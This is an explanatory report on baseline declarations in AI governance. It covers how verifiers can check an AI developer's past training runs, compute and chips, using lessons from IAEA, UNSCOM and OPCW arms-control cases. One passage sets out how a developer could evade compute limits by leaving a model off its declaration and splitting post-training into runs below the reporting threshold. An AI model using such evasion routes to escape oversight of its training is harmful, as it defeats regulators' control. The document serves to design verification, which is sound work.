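# Declaring and Verifying an AI Developer's Past Training Runs and Capabilities

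## What a baseline declaration is and why later monitoring depends on it

A baseline declaration is an AI developer's first formal account of the models it has trained, the computing power used to train them, what those models can do, and the computing hardware available to it. The developer may be a company answering to a regulator, or a state answering to other states under a treaty. The regulator interprets every later report, such as an announcement of a new training run, by comparing it with this declaration. If the declaration is wrong, the regulator will misread even an honest report.

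The verifier is whoever does the checking, which may be a regulator, an international body, a rival state or an auditor. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, calls the other side the prover because it must credibly show that it follows the rules. Under some treaties a state is both, proving its own compliance while checking everyone else's. A verifier is needed because self-reporting does not replace outside oversight, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's brief *Verification of Frontier AI*.

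### Models, training runs and FLOP

A modern AI model consists mostly of numbers, called weights or parameters, that determine how it turns an input into an output. The largest models have hundreds of billions or even trillions of weights, which are adjusted during training. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025), a draft treaty with commentary, defines a training run as any computational process that optimizes a model's parameters. This includes the large initial run, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and searches over settings, as long as the weights change. Writing a better prompt doesn't count because it doesn't change the weights.

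During a training run, the developer saves copies of the weights at intervals, called checkpoints. The final checkpoint is usually what the public knows as "the model", but an earlier one is also a working model, and anyone who has it can resume training from it.

Pre-training is the first large run, in which a model learns general patterns from a large amount of data. Post-training is any training that comes afterwards. Scher and colleagues add a provision that any training on a model that existed before the agreement took effect counts as post-training, whatever its purpose. This matters for baselines because a verifier who doesn't know which models existed on that date can't always tell which limit applies to a run.

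The size of a run is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, it took. People write the totals in powers of ten, so 1e24 FLOP is a 1 followed by 24 zeros. AI chips are processors specialized for this arithmetic. Nvidia's H100, the usual reference chip, does up to 989 trillion FLOP per second at 16-bit precision. Sixteen of them running at full speed for a week perform about 1e22 FLOP. A run of 4e24 FLOP would take the same sixteen chips eight years, though a thousand H100s could finish it in about seven weeks at full speed, or roughly three months at a more realistic half speed. Many proposed rules are about compute (the usual shorthand for computing power) because large runs need a lot of machinery, which is easier to find than code.

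### Correct is not the same as complete

Suppose a developer declares five models. The declaration is correct if the stated training compute, dates and abilities are accurate for all five, and complete if the developer trained no others. A fully correct declaration can still leave out the only model that people were worried about.

The distinction between correctness and completeness comes from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states keep civilian nuclear material out of weapons. According to an IAEA training course, checking correctness provides assurance that nobody has diverted declared material, while checking completeness provides assurance that no undeclared material exists. The agency focused mostly on declared sites until the 1990s, when it widened its approach after discovering undeclared material and activities in some states. It now judges whether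 opening inventories are both correct and complete, as it did for the United Arab Emirates, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA verifies UAE nuclear material inventory* (2017).

Whether a declaration is complete depends on what must be declared. The IAEA's safeguards glossary (2022) defines undeclared nuclear material as material that a state is required to declare but has not. The same should hold for AI. If the rule covers only models above 1e24 FLOP, a developer's declaration can be complete without a small translation model. According to the glossary, absolute assurance is impossible, and the agency aims for credible assurance instead. That seems like the right goal for AI as well.

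*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the job of checking large-scale compute use in nearly the same way. One part is to verify that declared uses were what the developer said they were. The other is to verify that there are no undeclared uses, which means accounting for what known data centers did and making sure that nobody has hidden others. When checking a declared model, the verifier starts with a file, a date and a claimed number. Finding an undeclared model is much harder, because the verifier has to search everywhere the developer might have put it.

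### The opening-stock problem

Nuclear accounting shows most clearly why a mistake in the first declaration is worse than a mistake in a later one. The IAEA's *Nuclear Material Accounting Handbook* (2008) sets out the basic sum:

book inventory = previous physical inventory + increases − decreases

The book inventory is the amount of material that should be present. Inspectors then establish how much is present, and the difference is called "material unaccounted for" (MUF). The U.S. Department of Energy's *Material Unaccounted for* gives the formula as MUF = (PB + X − Y) − PE, where PB is the beginning physical inventory, X the increases, Y the decreases and PE the ending physical inventory. Each period's ending inventory becomes the next period's beginning inventory. The first PB comes from the state's initial report, which the state must submit to the agency within 30 days of the end of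 the month in which its safeguards agreement takes effect.

If the opening declaration is false, the books can still balance. For example, a state might hold 100 kg of plutonium but declare only 90, keeping the other 10 in an undeclared building. Over the year it produces 20 kg and ships out 5, so the book inventory is 90 + 20 − 5 = 105 kg. Inspectors check the declared stores and find 105 kg. Material unaccounted for (MUF) is therefore zero, and the next year opens at 105 kg when the true figure is 115 kg. Every later year also balances without another false entry, because each opening figure carries the original error forward.

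A physical count would catch this error if the 10 kg were in a declared store. Inspectors would find 115 kg against a book figure of 105 kg, a MUF of minus 10 kg, and ask questions. But they count only what is in the places they visit, and the opening declaration largely determines those places, so material left off the declaration tends to be left out of the count too.

A ledger of AI models would follow the same arithmetic. Models at the end of the year equal models at the start, plus those trained or acquired, minus those deleted. It would be weaker than the nuclear ledger in two ways. First, a model is a file, so inspectors can't weigh it, and recorded deletions are nearly useless as evidence because a developer who deletes one copy of the weights in front of an inspector may have another. Second, the owner of a hidden model can train it further or use its outputs to train others, so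 one missing entry can lead to many, while 10 kg of hidden plutonium stays 10 kg. Compute is more like plutonium because, as the UN Scientific Advisory Board points out, it is physical and measurable, whereas data and algorithms are easy to copy.

### Which rules need a history

How much any of this matters depends on the rule the verifier is trying to enforce. Some rules hardly look at the past.

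| Rule | What the verifier must know about the past | What one missing model does |
|---|---|---|
| Notify an authority before any large run | Almost nothing | Leaves the rule intact |
| No new run above a set size | Which models predate the rule | Lets a later, forbidden run pass as an old one |
| No large post-training of existing models | Which model each run started from, and perhaps what earlier runs added | Lets a permitted run build on something unknown |
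| No model above a set total of compute | Every run in each model's ancestry | Makes the total too low |
| No model more capable than today's best | The best capability on the start date | Puts the ceiling in the wrong place |
| Every existing model must meet some duty | The full list | Lets that model escape the rule |

A notification scheme of the kind the UN Scientific Advisory Board describes is one of the easier forms of monitoring to start, because it needs no record of earlier training. A developer tells its government or an international body before it trains a highly capable model, and the company that rents out the computing power checks that the notice exists before it grants access.

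A cap on new runs is nearly as easy, but it has a loophole that only a baseline closes. Suppose an inspector finds an unfamiliar 3e24-FLOP model two years after a 1e24-FLOP cap took effect, and the developer says it trained the model before the cap. The inspector has to disprove that claim unless the developer's existing models were listed on the start date. If there is such a list and the model isn't on it, the developer has either broken the cap or left the model out of its declaration. So even this rule needs a list of model names and sizes, though it needs little detail about how each model was made.

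Limits on post-training require more from a baseline declaration. If the limit applies to each run separately, a developer could add nearly 1e24 FLOP to a model through eleven runs of 9e22 FLOP without any run crossing a 1e23 threshold. The obvious fix is to keep a running total for each model, which has to start from the compute used before monitoring began. If the rule caps a model's total compute, including pre-training, that starting figure is usually most of the total, because the pre-training has already happened.

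Capability ceilings are harder still. Scher and colleagues say they would prefer to limit training by what the resulting system can do, but settle for compute because nobody can predict this with confidence before training. A rule that forbids exceeding existing capabilities also requires measuring those capabilities on the start date, and developers have reasons to distort the measurement. A developer may overstate its capabilities if the ceiling is set by its best existing model, since a higher ceiling would allow it to train more capable systems, or understate them if capable models are subject to expensive security or testing duties.

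Other duties apply to every existing model, such as a requirement to test them all for dangerous abilities or to secure their weights. For these rules, the baseline is the list of what is regulated, so a developer that leaves a model off the list exempts it from the rules. The list need not be long. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models above 1e24 FLOP worldwide as of mid-2025, and the number can only have risen since.

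### A model nobody declared

Scher and colleagues' draft agreement would ban new training runs above 1e24 FLOP and post-training above 1e23 FLOP on models from before the agreement. It would also require advance reports of any training above 1e22 FLOP.

A developer trains a model with 4e24 FLOP, about the figure Scher and colleagues give for DeepSeek-R1. The training breaks no rule because it finishes before the agreement takes effect, but the developer leaves the model out of its baseline declaration. Six months later, the developer post-trains the model with 9e22 FLOP and reports that run, including the code, the data and an estimate of the compute.

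The verifier finds that the code does what the developer said and that the estimate of 9e22 FLOP is accurate. The run is legal because it is under 1e23. The verifier's records now show that this developer has done 9e22 FLOP of training since the start date and has no model anywhere near 1e24. In fact, the developer has just improved a model whose training now totals 4.09e24 FLOP, about 45 times what the records show and four times what the law allows for any new run. The verifier is therefore wrong about what models exist, even though every monitored entry complies.

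The verifier might notice this. The draft gives the verifier a right to checkpoints, including the final model, as does a near-identical clause published on its own as *Article IV*. The model would be stronger than one trained from scratch with 9e22 FLOP, which would be fairly weak, so an inspector who tested it would want to know what the developer started from. The developer could plausibly claim to have started from an openly released model of about the same size. To check that claim, the verifier has to use its right to checkpoints and compare the weights. Under *Article IV*, 30 days of silence from the inspecting body counts as approval, though the body can extend the period by asking. Scher and colleagues are stricter and want written approval from American and Chinese inspectors who are physically at the site.

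The developer could also avoid the question by splitting the training into smaller runs. Both texts exempt runs below 1e22 FLOP from oversight, and ten runs of 9e21 add up to the same 9e22. Whether that is legal depends on whether the verifier counts them as ten runs or one, but if the starting model isn't on any list, the verifier would probably have no reason to ask.

### Why not just start the clock today?

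The case for skipping the baseline declaration and monitoring only from the start date is serious, and it is stronger than supporters of verification tend to admit.

First, a hidden model's advantage shrinks as training becomes more efficient. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year, as methods and data improve. At that rate, a run of about 1.3e24 FLOP would match the hidden model above after one year, a legal run of 1e24 FLOP would match it after fifteen months, and a run of 1.5e23 FLOP would match it after three years. This weakens the case for spending years and a lot of political capital searching for a model that any law-abiding competitor will soon be able to match.

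A baseline declaration also can't undo copying. The weights of many large models are already public, and Scher and colleagues accept that nobody can stop people from using them, so even a complete list of these models would not bring them back under control. A full history may also be impossible to recover. A meter fitted to a data center today has no readings from last year, and even a willing developer can't produce good logs if it never kept them. Insisting on a full history could delay monitoring that would work well from now on. A verifier could instead accept weaker assurances about the years it cannot reconstruct.

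A related objection is that it would be enough to register new chips as they leave the factory, because production is growing so fast that they will soon far outnumber the existing chips, which will then matter little.

I think the ageing argument is good under light regulation but poor under strict regulation, where regulators would care most about hidden models. The threefold yearly fall comes from continued research into better methods, which Scher and colleagues' treaty would restrict. If the restriction works, the fall slows or stops, legal runs stay under 1e24 FLOP, and a hidden 4e24 model remains ahead of anything its owner's rivals may lawfully train for as long as the treaty lasts. A more effective restriction therefore makes the models that existed before the treaty more valuable.

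An old model, even an unremarkable one, can also be the starting point for a better model and save its owner nearly all the compute needed to train it. In the example, the monitored run supplied only about 2% of the total compute. Scher and colleagues set their post-training limit ten times lower than their limit on new runs for a similar reason. They acknowledge that they can't stop people from using released weights, but consider it feasible to prevent large modifications. This is also a fair answer to the point about copying. If a model is already public, the verifier mostly needs to recognize when someone has used it as the base for a new one.

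The reply is even stronger for chips. Scher and colleagues argue that the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the world's total. At half their top speed, 10,000 undeclared H100s could do a 1e24-FLOP training run in a little over two days, even if the world's stock of chips grew tenfold and their share of it fell to a tenth of what it was. The danger also grows each year as better training methods let the same chips reach a given capability in less time. Voluntary declarations would not be enough, because Scher and colleagues expect that some owners would refuse and that the US and Chinese governments would each assume the other was hiding chips.

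A baseline's records of models and chips become outdated at different speeds. If the threefold estimate holds, a four-year-old model trained with 1e24 FLOP is about as capable as a new one trained with 1.2e22, barely above the level at which the draft treaty starts to apply. If the industry is still advancing quickly, a regulator who mainly wants notice of future runs could therefore limit the lookback period for models (the span of past time the declaration must cover) to a few years and lose little. Under a treaty that freezes progress, regulators can't rely on older models falling behind in this way. In both cases, the declaration has to count every working chip, regardless of age.

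## How initial declarations fared in arms control

For decades, states have made initial declarations about their uranium, plutonium, missiles and nerve agents. Some declarations withstood scrutiny, some were discredited within months, and some remained unresolved more than ten years later. The IAEA checked declarations by South Africa, North Korea and Iraq in the same few years, using similar methods. The results differed mainly because of what evidence had survived and whether the government wanted inspectors to see it.

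### South Africa: fifteen years of uranium

South Africa made highly enriched uranium, which can fuel a nuclear weapon, between 1978 and 1989. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and leaves a much larger quantity of depleted uranium. The country's safeguards agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) took effect on 16 September 1991, and on 30 October South Africa filed an initial report listing its nuclear material and facilities. The IAEA's member states had already asked the agency to verify that the country's inventory was complete.

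The IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992) describes how a team of senior inspectors checked South Africa's initial declaration. The government first offered the operating records of the Pilot Enrichment Plant, which had made the highly enriched uranium and had since closed. The team considered this insufficient. South Africa then added the plant's accounts, its electricity use since 1980, the records of a second enrichment plant, a history of imports and other movements of material, and the operator's yearly figures for missing material. Safeguards agreements require states to keep records for only five years, but many of these went back to the mid-1970s. The team could not read them all, so it checked a random selection for consistency and studied the periods when production had risen or fallen.

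The main test was a balance. Enrichment moves uranium-235 around without creating or destroying it, so apart from small losses the amounts should satisfy:

uranium-235 in the feed = uranium-235 in the enriched product + uranium-235 in the depleted uranium

The operator of one enrichment plant had measured its enriched product carefully, but had no formal programme for measuring the depleted uranium, which the managers considered almost worthless. In a hypothetical plant, 710 kg of uranium-235 enters, 250 kg leaves in the enriched product and 460 kg leaves in the depleted uranium. A 5% error in measuring the depleted uranium would be 23 kg, close to the 25 kg that the IAEA treats as enough for one weapon. Critics call the IAEA's figure too high, according to Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*.

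The team therefore turned to evidence that didn't depend on the bad measurement. It compared the declared output with electricity use, logs of which parts of the plant had been running, and registers of what went in and came out. It also analyzed many samples of the uranium. The records agreed with one another and with the declared production over the plant's fifteen years. In September 1992 the agency reported that it had found no evidence that the inventory was incomplete, although the balances for both enrichment plants still showed apparent discrepancies.

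Six months later, South Africa's president announced that the country had once had nuclear weapons. It had built six and part of a seventh. According to the IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993), the weapons makers had melted down all the highly enriched uranium and returned it to the civilian atomic energy corporation by 6 September 1991, ten days before the safeguards agreement took effect. The initial report therefore included the uranium, as the agreement required, but not its past use in weapons, which South Africa had no duty to reveal.

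South African officials had also misled the inspectors about some of the sites. In 1992 they showed the team a building at Vastrap, in the Kalahari desert, and said the air force used it for storage and as a workshop. The team correctly reported no evidence of nuclear testing there, but Vastrap had two shafts dug for underground nuclear tests, which the government admitted only in 1993. Officials had mentioned an abandoned plan for a research reactor near Mosselbay without explaining that it could have produced plutonium and tritium for weapons.

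After the announcement, the IAEA extended its audit to the state arms company that had built most of the weapons. It compared the company's dismantling records with the atomic energy corporation's accounts and concluded that all the highly enriched uranium had come back. Other parts of the history could not be recovered. The government had finished destroying the programme's technical documents the day before the announcement, and neither organization had recorded how much natural and depleted uranium went to the weapons makers, because they regarded it as ordinary metal. After four more visits and a review of many thousands of operating records, the agency had reduced the discrepancy at the pilot plant to a normal level of uncertainty. By September 1993 it had carried out 22 missions and more than 150 inspections, but the discrepancy at the second plant, which made only low-enriched uranium,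 was still unresolved.

This is probably the best result to expect from a reconstruction. It took almost two years, even though the government had already given up its weapons, let inspectors go wherever they asked and happened to have kept its old paperwork. It also suggests two problems for an AI baseline. People keep poor records of whatever they consider worthless at the time, which at an AI company would include failed runs and small experiments. A rule that covers only what exists today can produce a truthful declaration that omits most of what a verifier would want to know about the past.

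### North Korea: samples that contradicted the declaration

North Korea filed its initial report on 4 May 1992, less than a month after its safeguards agreement took effect. The report listed a nearly finished reprocessing plant at Nyongbyon, designed to chemically separate plutonium from used reactor fuel. The government said the plant had separated plutonium only once, in 1990, producing a small amount from damaged fuel rods. Inspectors took samples of the plutonium and the waste, and by July the results conflicted with this account.

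The test relies on isotopes, which are variants of an element with different weights. The longer fuel stays in a reactor, the larger the share of heavier plutonium isotopes in it, so plutonium and waste from the same batch should match. The amount of americium in the plutonium also shows roughly when it was separated, because reprocessing removes any americium already present and plutonium-241 then decays into more at a known rate.

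In this case the plutonium and the waste did not match, which showed that the declared history was false. Hans Blix, the agency's head, compared them to two gloves from different pairs in a briefing to the UN Security Council published by the IAEA (1993). There had to be more waste that matched the declared plutonium, and more plutonium that matched the declared waste. The analysis also suggested that North Korea had reprocessed fuel several times, but it could not establish the true history, including whether the missing plutonium amounted to grams or kilograms.

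To learn more, the inspectors needed the rest of the waste. A few kilograms of plutonium take up no more room than a fist, but Blix estimated that separating one kilogram leaves about 200 cubic metres of waste. Satellite images showed two likely storage sites. The first was a building where agency officials had seen a single storey containing military equipment in September 1992, but images from its construction showed another storey underneath. At the second, somebody had covered what looked like a waste store with earth, removed the road and planted trees.

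North Korea refused access to both sites, saying that they were military and that the agency should not be using information from a third party. On 9 February 1993 the agency formally demanded a special inspection, and on 12 March North Korea announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993) records that the agency's board found the country in non-compliance on 1 April, less than eleven months after the initial report.

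A second source of evidence disappeared the following year. North Korea said that the fuel in its small reactor was the first it had ever loaded. If so, it could not have taken plutonium from an earlier load. Inspectors could have tested the claim by measuring selected fuel rods, but they had to be present during unloading to choose and secure those rods. In May 1994 North Korea began unloading the reactor without letting them do so. It rejected three compromise procedures, and by early June the opportunity was gone. The IAEA's *Implementation of the Agreement Between the Agency and the Democratic People's Republic* (1994) calls the situation irreversible.

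The IAEA kept some knowledge of North Korea's declared sites, although that also had gaps. Between February 1993 and March 1994, cameras at the reprocessing plant stopped working at times, and inspectors later found broken seals. They had to use new samples and radiation measurements to judge whether the plant had operated in the meantime. *Implementation of the agreement between the Agency and the Democratic People's Republic* (Blix, 1996) still reported no progress on preserving the information the agency needed to verify the original declaration. North Korea ended monitoring on 31 December 2002, and *Application of Safeguards in the Democratic People's Republic of Korea (DPRK)* (IAEA, 2007) repeats that the agency had been unable to draw any conclusions about the country's nuclear activities since then.

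### Iraq: disclosures that were neither full nor final

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council required Iraq to declare and give up its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and its longer-range missiles. The IAEA handled the nuclear part and a new body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), handled the rest. Iraq submitted a series of what the UN called "full, final and complete" disclosures, then replaced them. For example, an amended version of the chemical disclosure was dated 25 March 1995, four years after the war, according to an UNSCOM report (United Nations, 1995).

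By that summer the inspectors thought they were close to finishing their work on Iraq's missile and chemical programmes. In its June report, summarized in *'Good overall picture' provided of military weapons capabilities*, UNSCOM expressed confidence about the extent of both past programmes. It did not think the remaining uncertainties looked like an effort to hide a continuing programme. However, it did not have a credible account of Iraq's biological work.

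On 8 August 1995, General Hussein Kamel, a former minister who had run Iraq's weapons programmes, arrived in Jordan. Twelve days later, as inspectors were preparing to leave Iraq, officials led them to a farm that supposedly belonged to his family. According to the IAEA, it held more than a hundred metal trunks and boxes of documents and materials. The agency counted hundreds of thousands of pages on the nuclear programme (United Nations, 1995), although Iraqi officials had been explaining until shortly before why such papers did not exist.

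The new material included evidence of a crash programme to make a bomb from the highly enriched uranium in reactor fuel that was under IAEA safeguards. Iraq never diverted the fuel, which the agency attributed to war damage to the necessary installations. In October UNSCOM told the Security Council that much of the new information contradicted Iraq's earlier declarations and that UNSCOM had to revise some of its own assessments (United Nations, 1995). Two months later UNSCOM reported that the disclosures had greatly sped up its work (United Nations, 1995). Without them, it would have needed long inspections and inquiries into Iraq's foreign purchases.

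The defection probably mattered more because the government feared what Kamel might say than because of what he said. The government could not be sure which of its lies he would expose, so it had a reason to hand over the documents first and blame him for hiding them. This is a reason to protect informants even when each knows only part of the story. The case should also make verifiers less sure of their own conclusions, since UNSCOM had given an optimistic assessment only seven weeks before Kamel left.

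Even after 1995, inspectors could not fully account for Iraq's weapons programmes. In January 1999, UNSCOM reported that it could not verify Iraq's biological declaration as a whole and therefore had no firm basis for a material balance (United Nations, 1999). Iraq had made verification harder by destroying weapons in 1991 without inspectors present. It then gave a false account of when it had destroyed some missile launchers, and coached its staff to support that account until 1997. By contrast, the Arms Control Association describes the IAEA's picture of Iraq's nuclear programme as relatively complete, though the agency would not claim absolute certainty that nothing remained.

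When inspections resumed in November 2002, UNSCOM's successor, UNMOVIC, started from the issues left unresolved in 1999 and reviewed Iraq's old declarations. After the 2003 invasion, American-led search teams found no stockpiles. Iraq's claim to have destroyed them had been largely true, but it had lied too often for anyone to believe it and had no reliable records of the destruction. An AI developer that says it deleted a model years ago would have similar trouble proving it, even if it had always been honest.

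### Syria: a declaration under repair since 2013

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a nerve agent attack near Damascus and under threat of American air strikes. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemical weapons material to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the body that enforces the convention. The OPCW announced in January 2016 that contractors had finished destroying the declared material, which had taken a little over two years during a civil war.

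Syria's initial declaration of its chemical weapons program was wrong. In 2014 the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) set up a special team to examine it, and Syria amended it repeatedly as the team raised questions. Some amendments added whole research and production facilities. Syria said one declared plant had never produced chemical weapons, but the OPCW had evidence that the plant had made nerve agents or loaded them into weapons. By early 2025 the team had opened 26 issues about the declaration and closed only seven. The open issues included possible undeclared quantities of chemical agents.

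After the Syrian government fell in December 2024, its successors invited the OPCW in, and during 2025 its staff began visiting places that the old government had never declared. The organization has said that more than a hundred additional sites may have played a part in the programme. It had to produce the inventory that Syria should have supplied in 2013. It now had the government's help, but war had damaged some sites and some of the people involved were gone.

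The biggest corrections to Iraq's and Syria's declarations came from political upheaval, and inspectors then checked what it revealed. South Africa's disclosure came as white minority rule was ending. In 1992, Romania's new government voluntarily told the IAEA that its predecessor had separated about 100 milligrams of plutonium in 1985 without reporting it. North Korea was the only one of these cases in which inspectors' own measurements contradicted the declaration, and its government could still stop them from finding out the rest.

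### Missiles are easier to count

The United States and the Soviet Union had much less trouble with their declarations about missiles. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned a whole class of land-based missiles, and the START agreements limited long-range weapons. The two sides exchanged lists of the number and location of these weapons, then inspected each other's declared sites to check the lists. The first INF inspections, called baseline inspections, had to take place between 30 and 90 days after the treaty took effect.

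Inspectors used simple methods. Baker reports that they mostly counted objects and measured their length. Each side could make 10 to 28 inspections a year, depending on the treaty. Each side also continued to update its lists as it moved or destroyed missiles. Some agreements also required unique identifiers, so that an inspector could check a particular object against its entry. Inspectors stayed permanently at a few factories. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari report in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* that for thirteen years, thirty Americans lived next to a missile plant at Votkinsk in Russia and watched what left the gate.

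Countable objects also let inspectors work from a sample. If a list contains N objects and d of the entries are false, the chance of finding at least one false entry by checking n at random is:

P = 1 − C(N − d, n) / C(N, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. With 200 objects and 20 false entries, checking just 25 gives a 94% chance of finding a problem. Baker gives 90–95% as the IAEA's own target when it samples containers of the most sensitive nuclear material. However, the chance of finding an object that is missing from the list is zero, whatever the size of the sample.

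Inspectors under the missile treaties went only to declared sites, so the treaties relied on satellites and spies to find undeclared missiles. This worked fairly well because missiles are large, need special bases and have to be test-flown now and then. But in 1990 East Germany revealed that it had SS-23 missiles, a type banned by the INF Treaty, which the Soviet Union had supplied and left out of its declarations. The Soviet government said that it had handed them over before signing the treaty.

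AI chips are the part of an AI baseline most like missiles. They are physical objects with serial numbers, and they sit in buildings that use a lot of electricity. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, proposes a confidential hardware report covering a data center's chips, servers, memory, networking and cooling, modelled on the itemized lists that nuclear facilities send to the IAEA. She rates its feasibility as low for now because no international body has the power to demand one. This obstacle mainly affects declarations between states, since a national regulator could get that power from its own legislature. There are also many more chips to declare than there were missiles. The two sides destroyed fewer than 3,000 missiles under the INF Treaty, while a single large data center can hold more than 100,000 chips.

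Unlike a missile, a model has no fixed location, and its owner can use it in private, whereas others can observe a missile's test flights.

### A form for past programmes that nobody checks

Since 1991, members of the Biological Weapons Convention have been supposed to use a form called Form F to describe any offensive or defensive biological weapons research since 1946. This is about as close as arms control comes to a declaration of past research, but the convention has no inspectors to verify it. Russia used the form in 1992 to acknowledge that the Soviet Union had run an offensive programme long after joining the convention. The US State Department has complained ever since that Russia never properly documented what happened to the programme's products.

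*Trust but Quantify*, by Wan, Miars and colleagues, scores the verification provisions of 31 arms control agreements out of 100. START I received 58.69 and the INF Treaty 53.74, compared with 18.82 for the Biological Weapons Convention. The ranking is plausible, but the scores depend on weights the researchers chose, and they measure what a treaty provides for, not whether the declarations made under it were true. Wan and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to politics, because two rivals of similar strength could each insist on inspecting the other, while treaties with many members tended to have weaker checks for equally dangerous weapons.

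An unverified declaration has limited value. It puts a government on record, so a later discovery can show that the government lied rather than just stayed silent. It also gives a new government or chief executive an obvious place to correct earlier claims. But a verifier can't use it as a baseline for later checks.

### Sites that no one declared

Baker found that when the IAEA focused on declared facilities in its early years, no state tried to divert a significant quantity of material from a facility under the agency's full safeguards, as far as he could identify. He also found that the system repeatedly failed to detect undeclared facilities. In each case, the weapons programme was discovered or abandoned before it had produced a weapon. Iraq came close enough to producing one to frighten governments into changing the rules.

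These findings suggest that inspections deterred cheating at declared sites, and that governments that wanted to cheat cheated elsewhere. A developer who expects close examination of every declared training run would have the same reason to carry out a forbidden run somewhere else.

The response, from the late 1990s, was the Additional Protocol, which a state can sign on top of its ordinary safeguards agreement. Under it, the state must also declare uranium mines and mills, certain waste sites, closed facilities, other buildings on nuclear sites, factories that make equipment such as centrifuges, and nuclear research that uses no nuclear material. Inspectors can visit these places at 24 hours' notice. They can also ask to take environmental samples almost anywhere else in the country, although the state may offer an alternative if it can't provide access.

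The more a state must declare, the harder it is to keep an omission hidden. A secret enrichment plant needs centrifuges from a factory and uranium from a mine. If the state declares the factory and the mine, inspectors can ask where the output went. If it hides them, it has more to conceal, and finding either one would be suspicious in itself because the state clearly had a duty to declare it. The AI equivalent would be for a developer to declare its models along with its chip purchases, leased computing power, closed data centers and perhaps large research teams.

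The protocol gave the IAEA the right to follow up leads about hidden sites, but no dependable way to find such sites by itself. Baker concludes that the agency still gets most of its leads from national intelligence services, and that nothing else could replace them. The agency does not claim that a state is free of undeclared facilities unless the state has a protocol in force.

Baker finds no known major failure of the strengthened system, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds because he also counts almost no attempts to pursue a weapon under the Additional Protocol, with Iran as the one exception. An undiscovered secret plant would also be missing from the record.

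### Nuclear archaeology and the traces of training

The inspectors in South Africa depended on paper records. In 1993 the physicist Steve Fetter proposed methods for checking past production with physical evidence instead, and called the field nuclear archaeology. He reasoned that a reactor's permanent parts hold a record of its use. The neutrons that turn uranium into plutonium also change some of the atoms in the structure around the fuel. Operators replace the fuel many times, but much of the structure stays in place for the reactor's whole life.

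The clearest version of the method uses reactors built from blocks of graphite, which contain traces of other elements such as boron. Neutrons destroy boron-10 quickly and leave boron-11 almost untouched, so the ratio between them falls in a predictable way:

R = R₀ × e^(−σΦ)

Here R₀ is the natural ratio, R is the ratio in the sample, σ is a known constant for how readily boron-10 absorbs neutrons, and Φ is the total number of neutrons that have passed through each square centimetre. If the ratio has fallen to half its natural value, Φ is 0.69/σ. Inspectors would take samples from many points, work out Φ at each, and use a computer model of the reactor to estimate how much plutonium it had produced. Because the method uses a ratio, they don't need to know how much boron the graphite originally contained.

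Fetter also proposed a test for enrichment plants. It compares the isotopes in a container of depleted uranium to determine whether the uranium was left over from making reactor fuel or weapon-grade material.

Under good conditions, specialists expect the graphite method to be accurate to within a few per cent. Whether that is accurate enough depends on how much plutonium the programme made. For a reactor that made 40 kg, a 5% error is 2 kg, well below the 8 kg that the IAEA treats as enough for a weapon. For a country that made 100 tonnes, the same error is 5 tonnes, enough for more than 600 weapons. Compute has the same problem. If a developer's past training totals 1e26 FLOP, a 5% error is 5e24 FLOP, five times the limit on a new run in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. The graphite method also requires samples from the reactor, so it can't reveal a reactor that nobody knows about.

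AI training leaves plenty of evidence behind, but little of it is physical in this sense.

| Evidence in nuclear work | Closest equivalent in AI training | How far a verifier can rely on it |
|---|---|---|
| Changed atoms in a reactor's structure | None in ordinary chips, which keep no tamper-proof lifetime count of their arithmetic | Not at all for past runs |
| Isotopes in separated plutonium | The weights of the finished model and its checkpoints | Useful if the developer kept the files and hands them over |
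| Large volumes of radioactive waste | Failed runs and discarded checkpoints | Poor, because deletion may leave nothing to find |
| A plant's electricity use | A data center's electricity use | Good for total activity, poor for telling training from serving users |
| Purchase and transfer records | Chip orders, cloud bills and job logs | Better when another company holds a copy |

Outside parties such as the power company, the chip seller and the cloud provider hold the evidence that a hostile developer would find hardest to remove. This evidence shows how much computing the developer could have done, and roughly when, but not what the computing was for. The evidence about what the developer trained is mostly in its own files. An AI verifier will therefore probably have to compare several sets of records, as the inspectors did in South Africa, and will seldom have evidence like the North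 Korean samples, which the government could not alter.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Andersson Sundén and colleagues identify three weak points in the comparison between arms control and AI. One is that some weapons materials, such as the nerve agent sarin, have no civilian use, while the same chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon. An AI inspector therefore has to judge whether a capability is dangerous, not just whether a substance is present. This affects a baseline's account of capabilities much more than its count of chips.

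Staffing is another difficulty. By one estimate, an international weapons inspector earns $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while a senior engineer at a leading AI company earns $500,000 to $3 million. This gap would especially affect a baseline, because reconstructing an old training run takes people who have done such work.

Another concern is how quickly AI changes. The chemical weapons inspection rules of 1997 still largely fit the technology they cover, whereas AI capabilities change substantially every 6 to 24 months. Reconstructing the history of South Africa's nuclear program took nearly two years. In that time, an AI developer might replace every model in its initial declaration.

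A verifier also has an advantage over arms inspectors when a company declares to its own government. A company can't easily leave its country's jurisdiction, whereas North Korea could turn inspectors away and leave the treaty. A regulator with the right legal powers can search the company's offices, question its staff under oath and fine it for lying. It can also approach former employees without waiting for a defection. When the declaring party is a state, or a government is protecting a company whose work it wants to keep secret, these advantages disappear and the record of states verifying each other's declarations applies in full.

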